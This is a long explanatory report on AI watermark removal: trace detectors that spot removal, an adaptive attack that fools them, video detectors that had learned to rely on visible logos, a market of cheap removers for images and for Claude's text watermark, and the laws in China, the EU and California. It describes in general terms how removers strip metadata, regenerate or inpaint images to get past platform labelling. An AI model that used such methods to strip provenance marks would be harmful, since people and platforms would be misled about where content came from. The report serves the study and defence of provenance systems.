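The researchers trained a separate trace detector for each of the six removers. For three of them, they took 157,984 photographs, artworks and AI images, ran half through the remover and left the other half clean. They then trained a standard image-recognition network to tell the two groups apart. They also gave 20,000 pictures from each group a random everyday edit, such as compression or rotation, so that the network wouldn't treat every edit as a sign of removal. They used smaller training sets for the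 other three removers.

With thresholds set to flag about 1% of clean images, each trace detector caught at least 99% of its remover's output. With thresholds set to flag 0.1% of clean images, the detectors caught between 93.7% and 99.8%. A single detector trained on all six removers caught 97.6% at the looser setting and 82.4% at the stricter one. Converting every image to an uncompressed format of equal size didn't change the results, so the detectors weren't relying on differences in the files.

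One regeneration method removed the watermark from only 2 of 186 images, yet the detector for its traces flagged 99.8% of the method's output. A positive result therefore means that an image has probably been through a certain kind of processing, not that it ever had a watermark.

In a further test, Goonatilake and Ateniese put 150 watermarked images through each of five removers. Of the 750 results, 317 lost their watermark and stayed close to the original. The trace detectors caught 316 of those.

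Cao and colleagues built a separate trace detector for MarkNull, which was not among the six removers. It runs a diffusion model backwards on an image, regenerates the image, and measures how much the result differs from the original. The result should nearly match an untouched AI image but differ more from an attacked one. The detector caught more than 90% of the attacked SleeperMark images with few false alarms. With some other watermarks, the scores of attacked and untouched images overlapped, especially after the faster version of MarkNull. All the untouched images were watermarked AI images, so the test doesn't show how the detector would handle real photographs, which the model might also reconstruct poorly.

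### Removers it has not seen

A platform usually won't know which remover someone used. *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal* (Evennou and Kijak, 2026) tests how much this matters. Evennou works at IMATAG, a watermarking company with an interest in showing that removal is risky.

They marked 5,000 photographs with Video Seal and TrustMark, attacked them with four removal methods, and trained one trace detector on the results. They then repeated the training four times, leaving out a different method each time. The table averages the detection rates for the two watermarks. Its last column gives the chance that the detector scores a random processed picture above a random clean one when the removal method was left out of its training. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

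| Removal method | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% | Separation when unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 68% | 25% | 0.77 |
| SANA-VAE | 88% | 37% | 0.87 |
| CtrlRegen | 88% | 40% | 0.98 |
| WMForger | 99.8% | 81% | 0.99 |

The detector still recognised the two methods that damage pictures most. When it hadn't been trained on the two subtler methods, it detected only 13.3% of the images from DiffPure and 36.5% of those from SANA-VAE.

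Evennou and Kijak argue that this gap matters less in practice because the subtle methods don't reliably remove the watermark. Their results only partly support that, since someone who knew which watermark an image carried could choose the method that works better on it. DiffPure failed on about 17% of the Video Seal images but removed TrustMark 98% of the time, while SANA-VAE removed every Video Seal mark but missed about a fifth of the TrustMark ones.

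A remover can also try to defeat the trace detector. With full access to the detector, Goonatilake and Ateniese made small changes to 6,000 images from CtrlRegen+, a regeneration method, to lower the detector's score. This worked on 99.97% of them. But a new detector trained on the altered images separated them perfectly from clean ones, and repeated attacks on the retrained detectors worked less than 2% of the time. The researchers didn't check whether the altered images had lost their watermarks. A platform that kept its trace detector private and retrained it regularly would be harder to fool, although it would first need examples of each new method.

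A smaller trial used 30 selected images and a version of the patch-inpainting attack with an added preference for natural-looking results. The attack removed the watermark from 26 images, and the trace detector caught all 26. The other four escaped the detector but still had their watermarks.

In theory, a watermark can be removed without leaving traces. The proof divides an image into content that the remover must keep and fine detail that it may replace, and assumes the watermark is only in the detail. If the remover draws new detail with exactly the probabilities found in clean versions of the same scene, its output follows the same distribution as clean images. No detector can then flag the output more often than it flags clean images, even with unlimited computing power and the secret key. In the simplest case, the watermark replaces bits that would be random in a clean image, and the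 remover overwrites them with new random bits.

Goonatilake and Ateniese don't know how to build such a remover for a real image generator. Better image models may help, since they produce more natural detail. DiffPure, the hardest method to detect in Evennou and Kijak's test, used the recent FLUX model.

### After compression and ordinary edits

Social platforms compress uploads, which can also blur the traces. Goonatilake and Ateniese measured this effect for UnMarker, using an earlier version of their trace detector.

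| JPEG compression after removal | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| Light | 96.6% | 91.9% |
| Moderate | 93.3% | 27.8% |
| Heavier | 74.5% | 28.2% |

The stricter setting, which a large platform would need, stops working well at moderate compression. In a separate test that imitated a social platform by compressing and resizing images, the separation score fell to 0.77 for UnMarker but stayed at 0.995 or higher for the other five removers, so UnMarker seems to be an exception. Evennou and Kijak likewise found that compression, blur and resizing had little effect on their detector. Strong added noise weakened it but also visibly damaged the picture. Goonatilake and Ateniese suggest training on images compressed the way a particular platform compresses them, but they haven't tried this.

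There is less evidence on ordinary AI editing. Evennou and Kijak's detector flagged only one of 1,000 new images from FLUX, so it doesn't react to everything AI-generated. Goonatilake and Ateniese tested lighter versions of the removers' processing, including inpainting that changed about 2% of the pixels, and got false alarms on 0.4% to 4% of the images. But a phone app that deletes a stranger from a photo may repaint far more than 2% of it, and some AI editors redraw the whole picture, as regeneration does. A trace detector analyzes only the resulting pixels, so it can't identify the purpose of an edit.

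Goonatilake and Ateniese cite research in which cropping and resizing erased one type of watermark while leaving the picture almost the same. Detecting such an edit would prove very little, because people crop and resize pictures all the time. Goonatilake and Ateniese warn that false accusation is a central risk, and they say platforms should treat a trace score as a reason to look further, not as proof of intent or of an image's origin.

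Suppose a platform receives a million images a day and one in a thousand has been through a watermark remover. At a 0.1% false positive rate, Evennou and Kijak's detector would catch between about 250 and 810 of those 1,000 images, depending on the method, and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so most of its flags would be wrong. Evennou and Kijak recommend using it to screen a limited number of prominent accounts, or to select images for a second check.

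### Detectors that had learned the logo

Removing a visible mark also leaves traces, but an AI-content detector won't necessarily use them and may have been relying on the mark itself. Wang and colleagues tested this in RobustSora with ten detectors of AI video. In the training data, the AI-generated clips kept their visible marks and the real clips had none, so a detector could get many answers right by learning to spot a logo.

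When the researchers removed the marks from 700 AI test clips, the share that each detector recognised fell by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. The best detector overall went from 78.4% to 69.3%. For four of the ten, the paper breaks down the loss by generator:

| Generator | DeCoF | MViT V2 | DuB3D-FF | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 11.1 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 9.7 |
| Sora | 6.9 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 4.7 |
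| KLing | 7.7 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| Open-Sora 2 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| Pika | 3.5 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 3.3 |

Sora 2 had the most prominent mark and caused the largest loss for every detector. Wang and colleagues put its effect at 11 to 14 points, but that range excludes the fourth detector. The marks from Pika and Open-Sora 2 were weaker, and some clips had none.

To test whether flaws from inpainting explain the loss, the researchers ran a placebo test on six detectors. They left the logo alone and inpainted a patch of the same size elsewhere in the frame. The detectors lost two points at most, so the missing logo accounts for most of the loss on Sora 2 clips. For Pika and Open-Sora 2, a two-point drop from inpainting could be a large part of the total.

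The reverse test also suggests that detectors rely on the logo. When Wang and colleagues put a fake Sora 2 mark on 600 real videos, nine of the ten detectors mistook more of them for AI. The increases were as large as nine points, though one was small enough to be chance. Adding clips with marks removed and clips with fake marks to the training data of the two strongest detectors recovered three to four points on each test.

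The explanation fits the detector D3 less well. D3 lost 6.6 points although it needs no training, so it can't have learned to associate logos with AI. It measures irregularities in motion, and the researchers suggest that the mark contributes to these. They didn't include D3 in the placebo test, so inpainting is another possible cause of the drop.

RobustSora shows how easily a detector can pick up this shortcut, but not how many commercial detectors have done so. Developers who collect AI clips from the web without checking for logos could easily repeat the mistake. Their tests would overstate how well the detector works on clips with the watermark removed, which is where users need it most.

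Chatbots also had trouble recognising AI-generated videos once the logo was gone. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, showed three chatbots 20 Sora videos built around false claims. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, Grok failed to identify unmarked videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. NewsGuard found that a visible mark also seemed to make the chatbots check a video's claims more thoroughly. But Gemini recognised images from Google's own generator in all five tests after the visible mark was removed, probably because they still carried SynthID. The test dates from January 2026, and newer models may do better.

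### Records outside the file

A trace detector can suggest that someone processed a picture, but it can't identify which generator made it. The provider can sometimes do so from its own records, which aren't deleted when someone edits a copy of the image. If a remover preserves the picture well, the result still tends to match the fingerprint in those records. Avoiding a match may require changing the image more than the user wants.

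When OpenAI launched the Sora app, it said its internal image and audio searches could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy", but it gave no error rate. It also said the searches built on systems already used for ChatGPT images. *Sora 2*, OpenAI's safety document for the model, says more cautiously that the tools help "assess" whether a video or audio clip came from the company's products.

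The Business & Human Rights Centre, which monitors companies, wrote to OpenAI in December 2025 about misleading videos of immigration raids and how easily people could hide the Sora mark. OpenAI replied, in the Centre's *OpenAI responds to concerns about Sora's alleged generation of dehumanising ICE raid videos*, that it had internal systems for determining whether a video was its own. Those systems would help OpenAI investigate a complaint or act against an account, but a journalist with a suspect clip has only OpenAI's public checker, which relies on the marks that a remover tries to destroy.

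If a provider opened its records to everyone, people could test altered fakes against them, as they can with a public watermark detector. The provider could instead answer requests from courts, election officials or newsrooms, but those asking would have to know which company to ask and trust its answer. A picture made with an open model on someone's own computer may not be in any provider's records.

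Records also help with tracing only as long as the company keeps them. OpenAI no longer offers Sora, but copies of Sora videos are still online. Tracing one that has lost its marks now depends on whether OpenAI has kept the archive and the search tools.

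## The market for watermark removers

People who want to remove a watermark from an image are more likely to use a ready-made website or app than to run a researcher's code. According to press reports, more of these tools appear whenever a company introduces a new watermark. Reporters have documented what the sellers offer much better than how well the tools work or how many people use them.

### From stock photos to Claude

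The early controversy was about photographers' logos. Around the start of 2023, the company Pixelbin drew complaints for a free browser and Android service that erased them in one click. According to techyes' *Watermark removal stock images shutterstock getty adobe*, photo editors could already do this but were less convenient and often cost money. Digital Camera World's *Daylight robbery AI can now remove your watermarks from photos* reported that the service was free for personal use but required a subscription for businesses, and questioned how it helped photographers. The photographer was clearly the victim, because the user wanted someone else's picture. People who remove an AI mark have usually made the picture themselves, so any harm falls on whoever later believes it is real.

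OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Within days, about half a dozen websites offered to remove the moving logo from its videos, and a search for "sora watermark" on any social network led to them. The three that 404 Media tried all worked. Hany Farid, a professor at UC Berkeley who studies manipulated images, said this was predictable because people had published removal code or services within hours of earlier models' release.

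The next rush was to remove watermarks from text. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its chatbot Claude would watermark its writing to comply with EU law. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, both "overcast" and "grey" fit. Normally a random number determines the choice, but the watermark uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can test whether the word choices in a long passage match it.

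Developers responded within days. Guillaume Meyer, a Paris entrepreneur, published the most popular remover for free on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users can star a project, much like bookmarking it, and Meyer's had over 4,500 stars by 13 August, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026). Six days later it had more than 14,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*, which cited a Business Insider article. US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week. Gizmodo's *People Are Rushing to Find Ways to Remove Claude's AI Text Watermark* reported that Meyer's project had over 15,000 stars and that thousands of users had copied the code.

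The removers may have arrived before the watermark did. The Next Web and Gizmodo both reported that marking had begun in early August, but Anthropic said in a post of 14 August that "future" Claude models would carry the watermark and that older ones would get it over the following months. If Anthropic's account is right, many of those thousands of people bookmarked a remover before their text contained a watermark. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that support the watermark.

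### The jewellery shop that didn't exist

Chinese sellers advertise, more specifically, that a platform's AI label will disappear. Xiong (2026) bought and tested several of these tools for *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险*, an investigation for the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily.

People usually found removal tools through tutorials on social media and short-video platforms. Some tutorials were by enthusiasts who pointed viewers to free open-source programs, but more were by people running a business. One led to an app that was supposedly a teleprompter for people filming themselves. It had many functions for removing marks and making images look less AI-generated, all reserved for paying members. Membership cost 19.8 yuan (about $2.80) a month or 198 yuan a year, and members earned cash back for recruiting others.

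On a second-hand marketplace, searches for phrases such as "remove AI" brought up dozens of listings, mostly priced between 1 and 10 yuan. The cover pictures were discreet, often a blurred screenshot or a plain background with a few words, but most descriptions promised that images would pass platform checks. Some sellers called their product a retouching tool.

Xiong generated several sets of pictures of handmade jewellery, bought two of the marketplace tools and joined the app. Posing as the owner of a small jewellery brand, the reporter opened accounts on several social platforms and uploaded the original pictures without declaring that AI had made them. Every platform labelled them within ten minutes. After processing the pictures, Xiong uploaded them again, and no platform labelled them, including one that had originally carried a visible "AI-generated" mark.

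Within a few days, the shop's new account had gained several followers, along with likes and comments. One person asked how to buy the earrings, which had never been made, and another wanted to discuss working together.

This is good evidence that cheap tools can defeat the labelling that platforms use day to day, but weaker evidence that the tools do anything sophisticated. The article doesn't give the number of pictures or platforms, and Xiong didn't upload a comparison set of pictures that had lost their metadata in some ordinary way. Those pictures might have escaped the labels too, which would mean that buyers had paid for a change that often happens anyway.

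Technical experts told Xiong that some of the tools rewrite the metadata fields that mention AI. Others also roughen the picture, because AI images tend to be unnaturally smooth and some detection programs look for that. Zheng Jianpeng, technical director of a compliance company in Shenzhen, called this a low-level form of evasion and said that a true invisible watermark would survive it. Xiong's article does not mention any test of this with a watermark detector. A second expert said that China's national standard reserves metadata fields for security data, which can expose tampering if companies use those fields.

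The tools succeed anyway, because platforms mostly check uploads' metadata for keywords to save computing power and avoid delays. A seller therefore only has to remove the marks that the platform looks for. The experts added that sellers keep updating their methods and that detection programs can lag behind.

### Prices and business models

Elsewhere, removal is often one function of a larger product. A buying guide by the marketing writer Neal Schaffer found that almost all the image watermark removers it covered had other functions too. Most were subscription photo editors, and several could process pictures in batches. Services that remove watermarks from text tend to sell a fixed amount of use. Toolradar's *Claude Watermark* lists the plans of one that limits use through monthly credits, so heavy users pay more.

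| Product | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stock-photo remover | Free for personal use, subscription for commercial use | Digital Camera World |
| Image-repair program | $29.99 licence with a year of updates | Neal Schaffer |
| Chinese marketplace listings | Mostly 1 to 10 yuan | Xiong |
| Chinese "teleprompter" app | 19.8 yuan a month or 198 yuan a year, with cash back for referrals | Xiong |
| Text remover, middle plan | $19 a month for 300,000 words | Toolradar |
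| Text remover, top plan | $49 a month for 1,000,000 words | Toolradar |
| Meyer's text remover | Free, open source | The Next Web |

The prices suggest how the tools work. Deleting metadata takes almost no computing power, so a seller can profit from a single payment of 1 yuan. Rebuilding an image costs more. Chen and colleagues put the graphics card rental for their selective inpainting attack at about 1.5 cents per image. At that rate, 10 yuan (about $1.40) would cover some 90 images, and a seller who offered unlimited use would lose money on heavy users. The cheapest tools therefore probably use a simple method or run on the buyer's own computer. Charging per image, directly or through credits, makes more sense for a service that has to pay for computing.

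Referral payments may also help explain why there are so many tutorials. Someone who posts a free lesson on avoiding AI labels can earn money each time a viewer joins the app.

### Claims that buyers cannot check

Some marks make it easier than others for a buyer to tell whether a remover worked. Anyone can see whether a logo is gone. Free checkers, including one from Anthropic for files that Claude has processed, read Content Credentials, and Google's public detector covers SynthID. Buyers can also easily test the Chinese tools by uploading a picture and waiting ten minutes.

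Anthropic's help page says the detector for Claude's text watermark is in private preview, open to approved organisations such as regulators, newsrooms, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses that must check their own output. So an ordinary customer can't check whether a remover has worked, and in most cases the seller can't either.

SC Media, summarising an investigation by the security site BleepingComputer, reported that claims of success were widespread and unverified, and that many of the tools stripped only metadata or hidden characters. Anthropic says its watermark adds no hidden characters, so removing them would leave that watermark intact.

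One service shows how confusing the market can be for buyers. TrustMRR's *Claude Watermark*, an entry in a directory of small software businesses, describes a free "checker" that looks for hidden web code, invisible characters, non-breaking spaces and long dashes. None of these is the watermark, which no outsider can check for without Anthropic's key or detector. The service also offers to rewrite the text, which could weaken the watermark, but the customer can't measure by how much. Toolradar lists automatic refunds for failed jobs, apparently for the same service, but a job that ran without errors and left the watermark intact wouldn't appear to have failed.

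On 13 August, SC Media reported that Meyer had admitted the tool couldn't yet do the rewriting needed to remove the watermark, so it received its first 4,500 stars before it had this essential function. The Next Web later reported that the tool does rewrite the text but doesn't guarantee that the watermark is gone.

The watermark can certainly be removed, but it is less clear whether particular products do so. Anthropic accepts that replacing every word would remove it, though light editing probably wouldn't. Thibaud Gloaguen, a researcher at ETH Zurich, told Business Insider that there will always be ways to remove it. In *Watermark sur Claude*, an article for the French site Journal du Geek, Jonniaux (2026) calls the sites that promise to erase Claude's signature a scam. That seems fair for a site that charges to delete invisible characters, but too harsh for a free program whose author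 admits its limits.

Buyers also take a security risk. Someone who installs a remover runs a stranger's code, and someone who uses a website hands over the file, which may be a client's unpublished campaign or a confidential report. SC Media's summary warns of a supply-chain risk, meaning that harmful code could enter an organisation through software its staff install. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed the security company's cases from the year to June 2026 and confirmed AI involvement in 34. In nearly all of them, attackers had built fake versions of legitimate AI sites and programs to infect people who wanted the real ones. The fakes imitated products such as Claude and ChatGPT, so these cases don't show that removers carry malware. But the market for removers would suit the same attackers, because demand rises suddenly, the sellers are unknown, and customers who are hiding their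 use of AI may be slow to complain.

### Why people want marks removed

Much of the demand for logo removal comes from people who want to use the picture. *Omni cannot be used as a tool for production of any kind*, a post on Google's developer forum, does not object to the invisible watermark on videos from Omni, a Google model, but says the visible logo makes them useless for anything from a social media post to a film. *Regression*, another post on the forum, reports that when a marked image was the starting frame of a video, Google's video tool treated the logo as an object in the scene, and it moved or warped from frame to frame. Neither writer was trying to hide the use of AI from Google or from anyone with a detector.

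Critics complain that Claude's watermark can mark people's own work, and some Claude subscribers cancelled. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gave the example of a press office that writes a release itself and uses Claude only to clean it up, format it or translate it. Meyer supports labelling in principle but told Business Insider that this technique "treats authorship as a binary thing". Sabrina Ramonov, an AI educator who made another free remover, wrote that watermarks "punish normal users, not bad actors".

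This fear is largely misplaced for proofreading but much better founded for translation and heavy editing, because Claude's watermark can appear only in words that Claude chose. If Claude corrects 10 words in a 400-word press release, Anthropic says there may be too few choices for the watermark to be detected. If Claude translates the release, it chooses every word, so the whole text carries the watermark even though a person did the thinking.

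*Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026), a blog post by a professor of internet law, defends Anthropic. The company says openly that a mark shows only that Claude may have processed the text, and Edwards blames any harsher conclusion on the people who draw it. She is right about what the watermark shows, but that won't comfort a novelist whose readers draw that conclusion anyway. Edwards reports that fiction writers were among the loudest critics because they feared for their reputations. She advises anyone in that position to avoid using Claude for any part of a text. She also finds it strange that Google introduced something very similar nearly three years earlier without the same outcry.

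Some users also object on privacy grounds. Anthropic says that its text watermark holds nothing that could identify a person, an organisation or a conversation, so it can reveal only that someone used Claude, but some people object even to that. Privacy is a stronger reason for removing metadata from images, because a manifest can record when and where someone made a file. Edwards says she strips the metadata from her own Word documents before posting them online.

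Some customers want to deceive. Gizmodo describes some of the people looking for watermark removers for text as workers who don't want others to know they use AI. The Chinese sellers promise to get pictures past platform checks, which appeals mainly to people who expect a label and want to avoid it. These people could include a jeweller who used AI to improve a photograph of real earrings, as well as someone advertising earrings they don't have.

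Rachel Tobac, head of the security training company SocialProof Security, told 404 Media that unmarked AI videos could support scams, move share prices or mislead voters. Her examples included a realistic video of a child begging their parents for bail money. She expected accounts that post viral AI clips to earn what they could in creator payments before platforms learned to catch them. She and Farid still wanted companies to use marks as a minimum.

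The same program can serve any of these customers, and the seller usually can't tell them apart. The seller's advertising is better evidence of their intentions than the software itself.

### Official ways to lose the logo

Some people have avoided the visible mark by paying the company that adds it. In March 2026, subscribers to Ultra, Google's top AI plan, complained that a logo had appeared on videos from its Veo model. According to PiunikaWeb's *Google One AI Ultra users report Veo watermark appearing on videos* (2026), an expert on a support forum said the system was failing to recognise their plan and applying the rules for the cheaper Pro plan, which include a visible mark. A video without the logo could therefore still be AI-generated, if its creator had paid for Ultra.

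That arrangement gave Pro subscribers a reason to look for a remover, since a cheap one would cost less than upgrading. Google largely removed that reason in August 2026 by making the visible mark optional for Gemini users, although SynthID and the C2PA metadata stay in the file. According to Android Authority, removing the mark was among the ten most popular requests when Google asked users for their biggest complaints. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* lists China among the countries where the law still requires a visible mark.

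The option should reduce honest demand for logo removers, because a designer with a new Gemini picture no longer needs one. People who still want a remover for such a picture must want to remove the invisible watermark or the metadata, and a larger share of them are likely to be hiding where the picture came from. Logo removers keep some legitimate uses, such as cleaning up older files or output from generators that have no such setting.

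### How many images lose their marks

None of the popular figures measures how many images have had watermarks removed. People who star a project on GitHub may never run the program. The 60% rise in searches is given without a starting number, so it could mean a rise from 1,000 to 1,600 or from a million to 1.6 million. The dozens of marketplace listings, and Gizmodo's estimate that dozens of tools claim to clean images and videos, indicate how many tools are on offer but not how many people have bought one.

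Figures for users and sales would be a better measure of demand. Ansh Aneja, a developer in Tokyo, said that a Claude watermark remover built on the day of Anthropic's announcement had gained 8,500 users in a day, but Business Insider couldn't verify this. Even if the figure is accurate, some of those people may only have visited the page. TrustMRR, which takes its figures from sellers' payment systems, shows no active subscriptions for the "checker" described above, but its connection to the payment data has expired and the last update was on 19 October 2026. One business with outdated data can't represent the whole market, but the number of new tools doesn't show how many people pay for them either.

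Edwards expects watermarks to mostly survive in everyday use because most people who are neither technical nor criminal will avoid "dodgy off-site apps". This is plausible, and there is so much marked material that even frequent removal could affect only a small share of it. Google had put SynthID on more than 20 billion items by November 2025, according to TechPlugged's *Google Adds AI-Image Detection to Gemini App Through SynthID Watermarking*, and on more than 100 billion by May 2026, an increase of roughly 80 billion in six months. If people had removed the watermark from a million of those new items every day, they would have removed it from about 180 million, or 0.2%. But the share could be far higher among images meant to deceive, where it matters most.

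Examples from social media don't settle the question either. 404 Media describes an AI video of a woman proposing to a stranger on a train. One copy on TikTok had almost five million likes and no watermark. The article doesn't say whether that copy ever had a watermark or, if it did, how it was lost.

A company with its own archive could get closer to an answer by taking a random sample of public posts, using fingerprints to find the pictures its generator had made, and counting how many no longer carried their marks. Missing metadata would mostly be the result of platforms deleting it. A missing logo used to be a better sign of deliberate removal, but since August 2026 the creator of a Gemini picture without one may only have changed a setting. A missing invisible watermark would be the most informative, because the watermark survives most ordinary handling and users can't switch it off.

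## Laws on removing marks and selling removers

China forbids selling tools that strip AI labels, but the developers who published removers for Claude's text watermark probably broke no EU law. Most laws on AI marks place duties on the companies that run generators, and some also bind platforms. Few apply to people who remove marks or sell tools for removing them. The table shows the law as of early December 2026.

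| | Generator | Platform | Person who removes a mark | Seller of a remover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Must add a visible label and metadata | Must check metadata and label posts | May not maliciously remove, alter or fake a label | May not supply tools for malicious removal |
| European Union | Must mark output in machine-readable form | Has encouragement to keep marks, but no duty | Faces no general ban, but professional users must disclose deepfakes | Faces no general ban |
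| California | Must mark output | From 2027, must not strip marks where feasible | Faces no ban in the state's AI Transparency Act | Faces no criminal penalty in that Act |

### Companies that run generators

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, meaning those who put a generator on the market under their own name, to mark its output in machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, gave generators already on the market until 2 December, which has just passed. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), images from before August don't need marks.

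A large provider that ignores the duty to mark images risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Open-source generators are not exempt. Anyone who modifies an existing generator and offers it under a new name becomes a provider, so deleting the watermarking step doesn't remove the duty. But Article 50 covers finished systems, not the bare models inside them, and developers release many open image models in that bare form. The Commission only encourages these developers to build marking in.

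The law requires marks to be robust "as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission reads this as covering deliberate attacks as well as everyday alterations. Providers needn't adopt techniques that are experimental or not yet on the market, and they may consider costs, but they must improve their marks as established practice improves. Gowal and colleagues at Google consider perfect security impossible, so a stricter reading would have imposed a duty providers couldn't meet.

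The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies that sign it must meet these general terms. For images, they must normally combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark. Their marking and detection must still work after an image is screenshotted, cropped, rotated, or printed and scanned. The code is less strict about attacks, since companies must assess how well their marks withstand removal, regeneration and copying but decide for themselves which threats are plausible. It sets no minimum detection rate, and companies use their own tests until common benchmarks exist.

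So a company whose watermark didn't survive regeneration could probably still comply, provided it had tested for this and no better method was ready for use. Edwards reaches much the same conclusion about Claude. She doesn't think a working remover puts Anthropic in breach of Article 50, because the law allows for the limits of the technology.

Signatories to the code must offer their detectors free of charge and may not limit the number of requests from journalists, fact-checkers or independent researchers. Google has signed, but its public website caps daily use, so it would need to give those groups separate, uncapped access. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to limit request rates as a defence against attackers. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work with one another's.

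Signing is voluntary. On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the providers' part, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Providers that don't sign must show that they comply in other ways. Under the amended Act, as published by the Council of the EU (2026), the EU's AI Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office will therefore decide how much robustness is enough for many of the largest generators.

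The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a visible label on images that could mislead, and a hidden label in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a reference number. Taking a screenshot of the image removes this metadata. The measures encourage invisible watermarks but do not require them.

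If a user asks, a Chinese provider may supply an image without the visible label, but the image must still contain the metadata. The service agreement must first make clear that the user is then responsible for labelling the image, and the provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

California's AI Transparency Act came into force on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, and Edwards describes the two laws' marking duties as very similar. India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. Services that let people make synthetic media must label it and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata or an identifier. They also may not let users remove the label or the metadata. This ban applies to the service, not to someone who edits a downloaded file at home.

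### Platforms

Chinese platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and label them according to what they find. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the user declares that AI made the file, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If both are missing but the platform detects a visible mark or other traces of AI, it labels the file as suspected of being AI-generated. In all three cases, the platform also adds its own record to the file.

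The Chinese central government requires platforms to check metadata, but their duty concerning other traces applies only if they detect some. The measures don't specify how thoroughly platforms must look for them. A platform that reads metadata and does little else can therefore argue that it has complied, which may help explain why cheap tools worked in Xiong's jewellery test.

EU law requires generators to attach signed metadata or something equally good, but it lets platforms delete that metadata. A platform that only hosts other people's pictures has no marking or labelling duty under Article 50, though the European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and help viewers detect AI content. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. Marks can help them do that, but this duty doesn't prohibit deleting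 metadata.

Signing the code changes little here. Meta, for example, must mark what its generators make, but Instagram is only encouraged to preserve the metadata on what people upload.

California will be stricter. According to Edwards, its Act will require large platforms not to strip marks "to the extent technically feasible". This duty starts in 2027, so it doesn't explain any improvement in the 2026 upload tests. The feasibility qualification may matter less than it seems, because a platform that already reads a manifest to label a post could hardly claim it couldn't find one.

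### People who remove a mark

Article 10 of China's measures forbids any organisation or individual to "maliciously" delete, alter, fabricate or conceal the required labels. People who post AI content must also declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The measures don't define "maliciously". Someone who crops out a logo but declares that the picture is AI-generated has hidden little, so they have a much stronger defence than someone who removes the metadata and makes no declaration.

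The EU has no equivalent ban. Article 50 instead requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, and the European Commission interprets both "professionally" and "deepfake" broadly. Regularly earning money from an activity makes it professional. A deepfake can show an object that doesn't exist, including a consumer product, if the object plausibly could exist and viewers would take the picture for real.

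If the jewellery shop had been a real business in the EU, its owner would probably have had to tell customers that AI made the pictures of the earrings. Not telling them would then break the law, whether the owner had paid for a remover or the marks had disappeared by accident. A private individual who posts deepfakes on social media for fun has no such duty, although other laws, such as those on fraud or defamation, may still apply.

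A company can also forbid removal in its contract with users. The code requires signatories to prohibit deliberate removal of metadata marks in their terms or documentation, with exceptions for purposes such as security audits and research. For open-source systems, a note in the documentation is enough. The code doesn't require signatories to prohibit the removal of invisible watermarks.

Edwards found nothing in Anthropic's consumer terms that directly mentions the watermark, but thinks that a ban on "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" could cover removing it. In that case, Anthropic could suspend the account or sue for breach of contract. She doubts that it would sue Guillaume Meyer, who wrote the most popular remover, because doing so would provoke hostility. Konrad Kollnig of Maastricht University told Business Insider that the terms don't appear to stop people from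 making or sharing removers, according to The Next Web.

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits passing off Claude's output as human work. Someone who removes a watermark to do that breaks the policy, and would also break it by passing off text that never had one.

In the United States, the closest federal rule is Section 1202 of copyright law, which forbids intentionally removing "copyright management information", such as the name of the author or owner, the title or the terms of use. The ban applies only if the person also knows that the removal will help or hide copyright infringement or, in a civil case, has reasonable grounds to know. Erasing a photographer's name to reuse the photograph without permission can meet both conditions.

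This law fits AI labels poorly because the words "AI-generated" don't identify an author or owner. The person removing the label usually made the picture, so no one else holds a copyright to infringe. US copyright law also doesn't protect images without a human author. The case would be stronger if someone deleted an artist's name from the manifest of a partly AI-generated work to copy the part the artist made.

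The COPIED Act, as senators introduced it in 2024 and again in 2025, would forbid people to knowingly remove or tamper with provenance information as part of an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. That could cover a seller who hides the origin of product pictures, whether or not anyone infringed a copyright.

### Sellers and developers of removal tools

Article 10 of the Chinese measures also forbids providing tools or services for malicious removal. Chen Qiugu, a lawyer in Shenzhen, told Xiong that people who sell such tools break this rule directly. The measures set no fines of their own and leave punishment to other laws and to the authorities responsible for the internet, telecommunications, policing and broadcasting.

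Chen said that developers and sellers may, in serious cases, commit the offence of assisting online crime if they keep helping customers who they know are using a tool for fraud, spreading rumours or fabricating evidence. Selling the tool to a shopkeeper who wants nicer-looking listings would not in itself meet that description.

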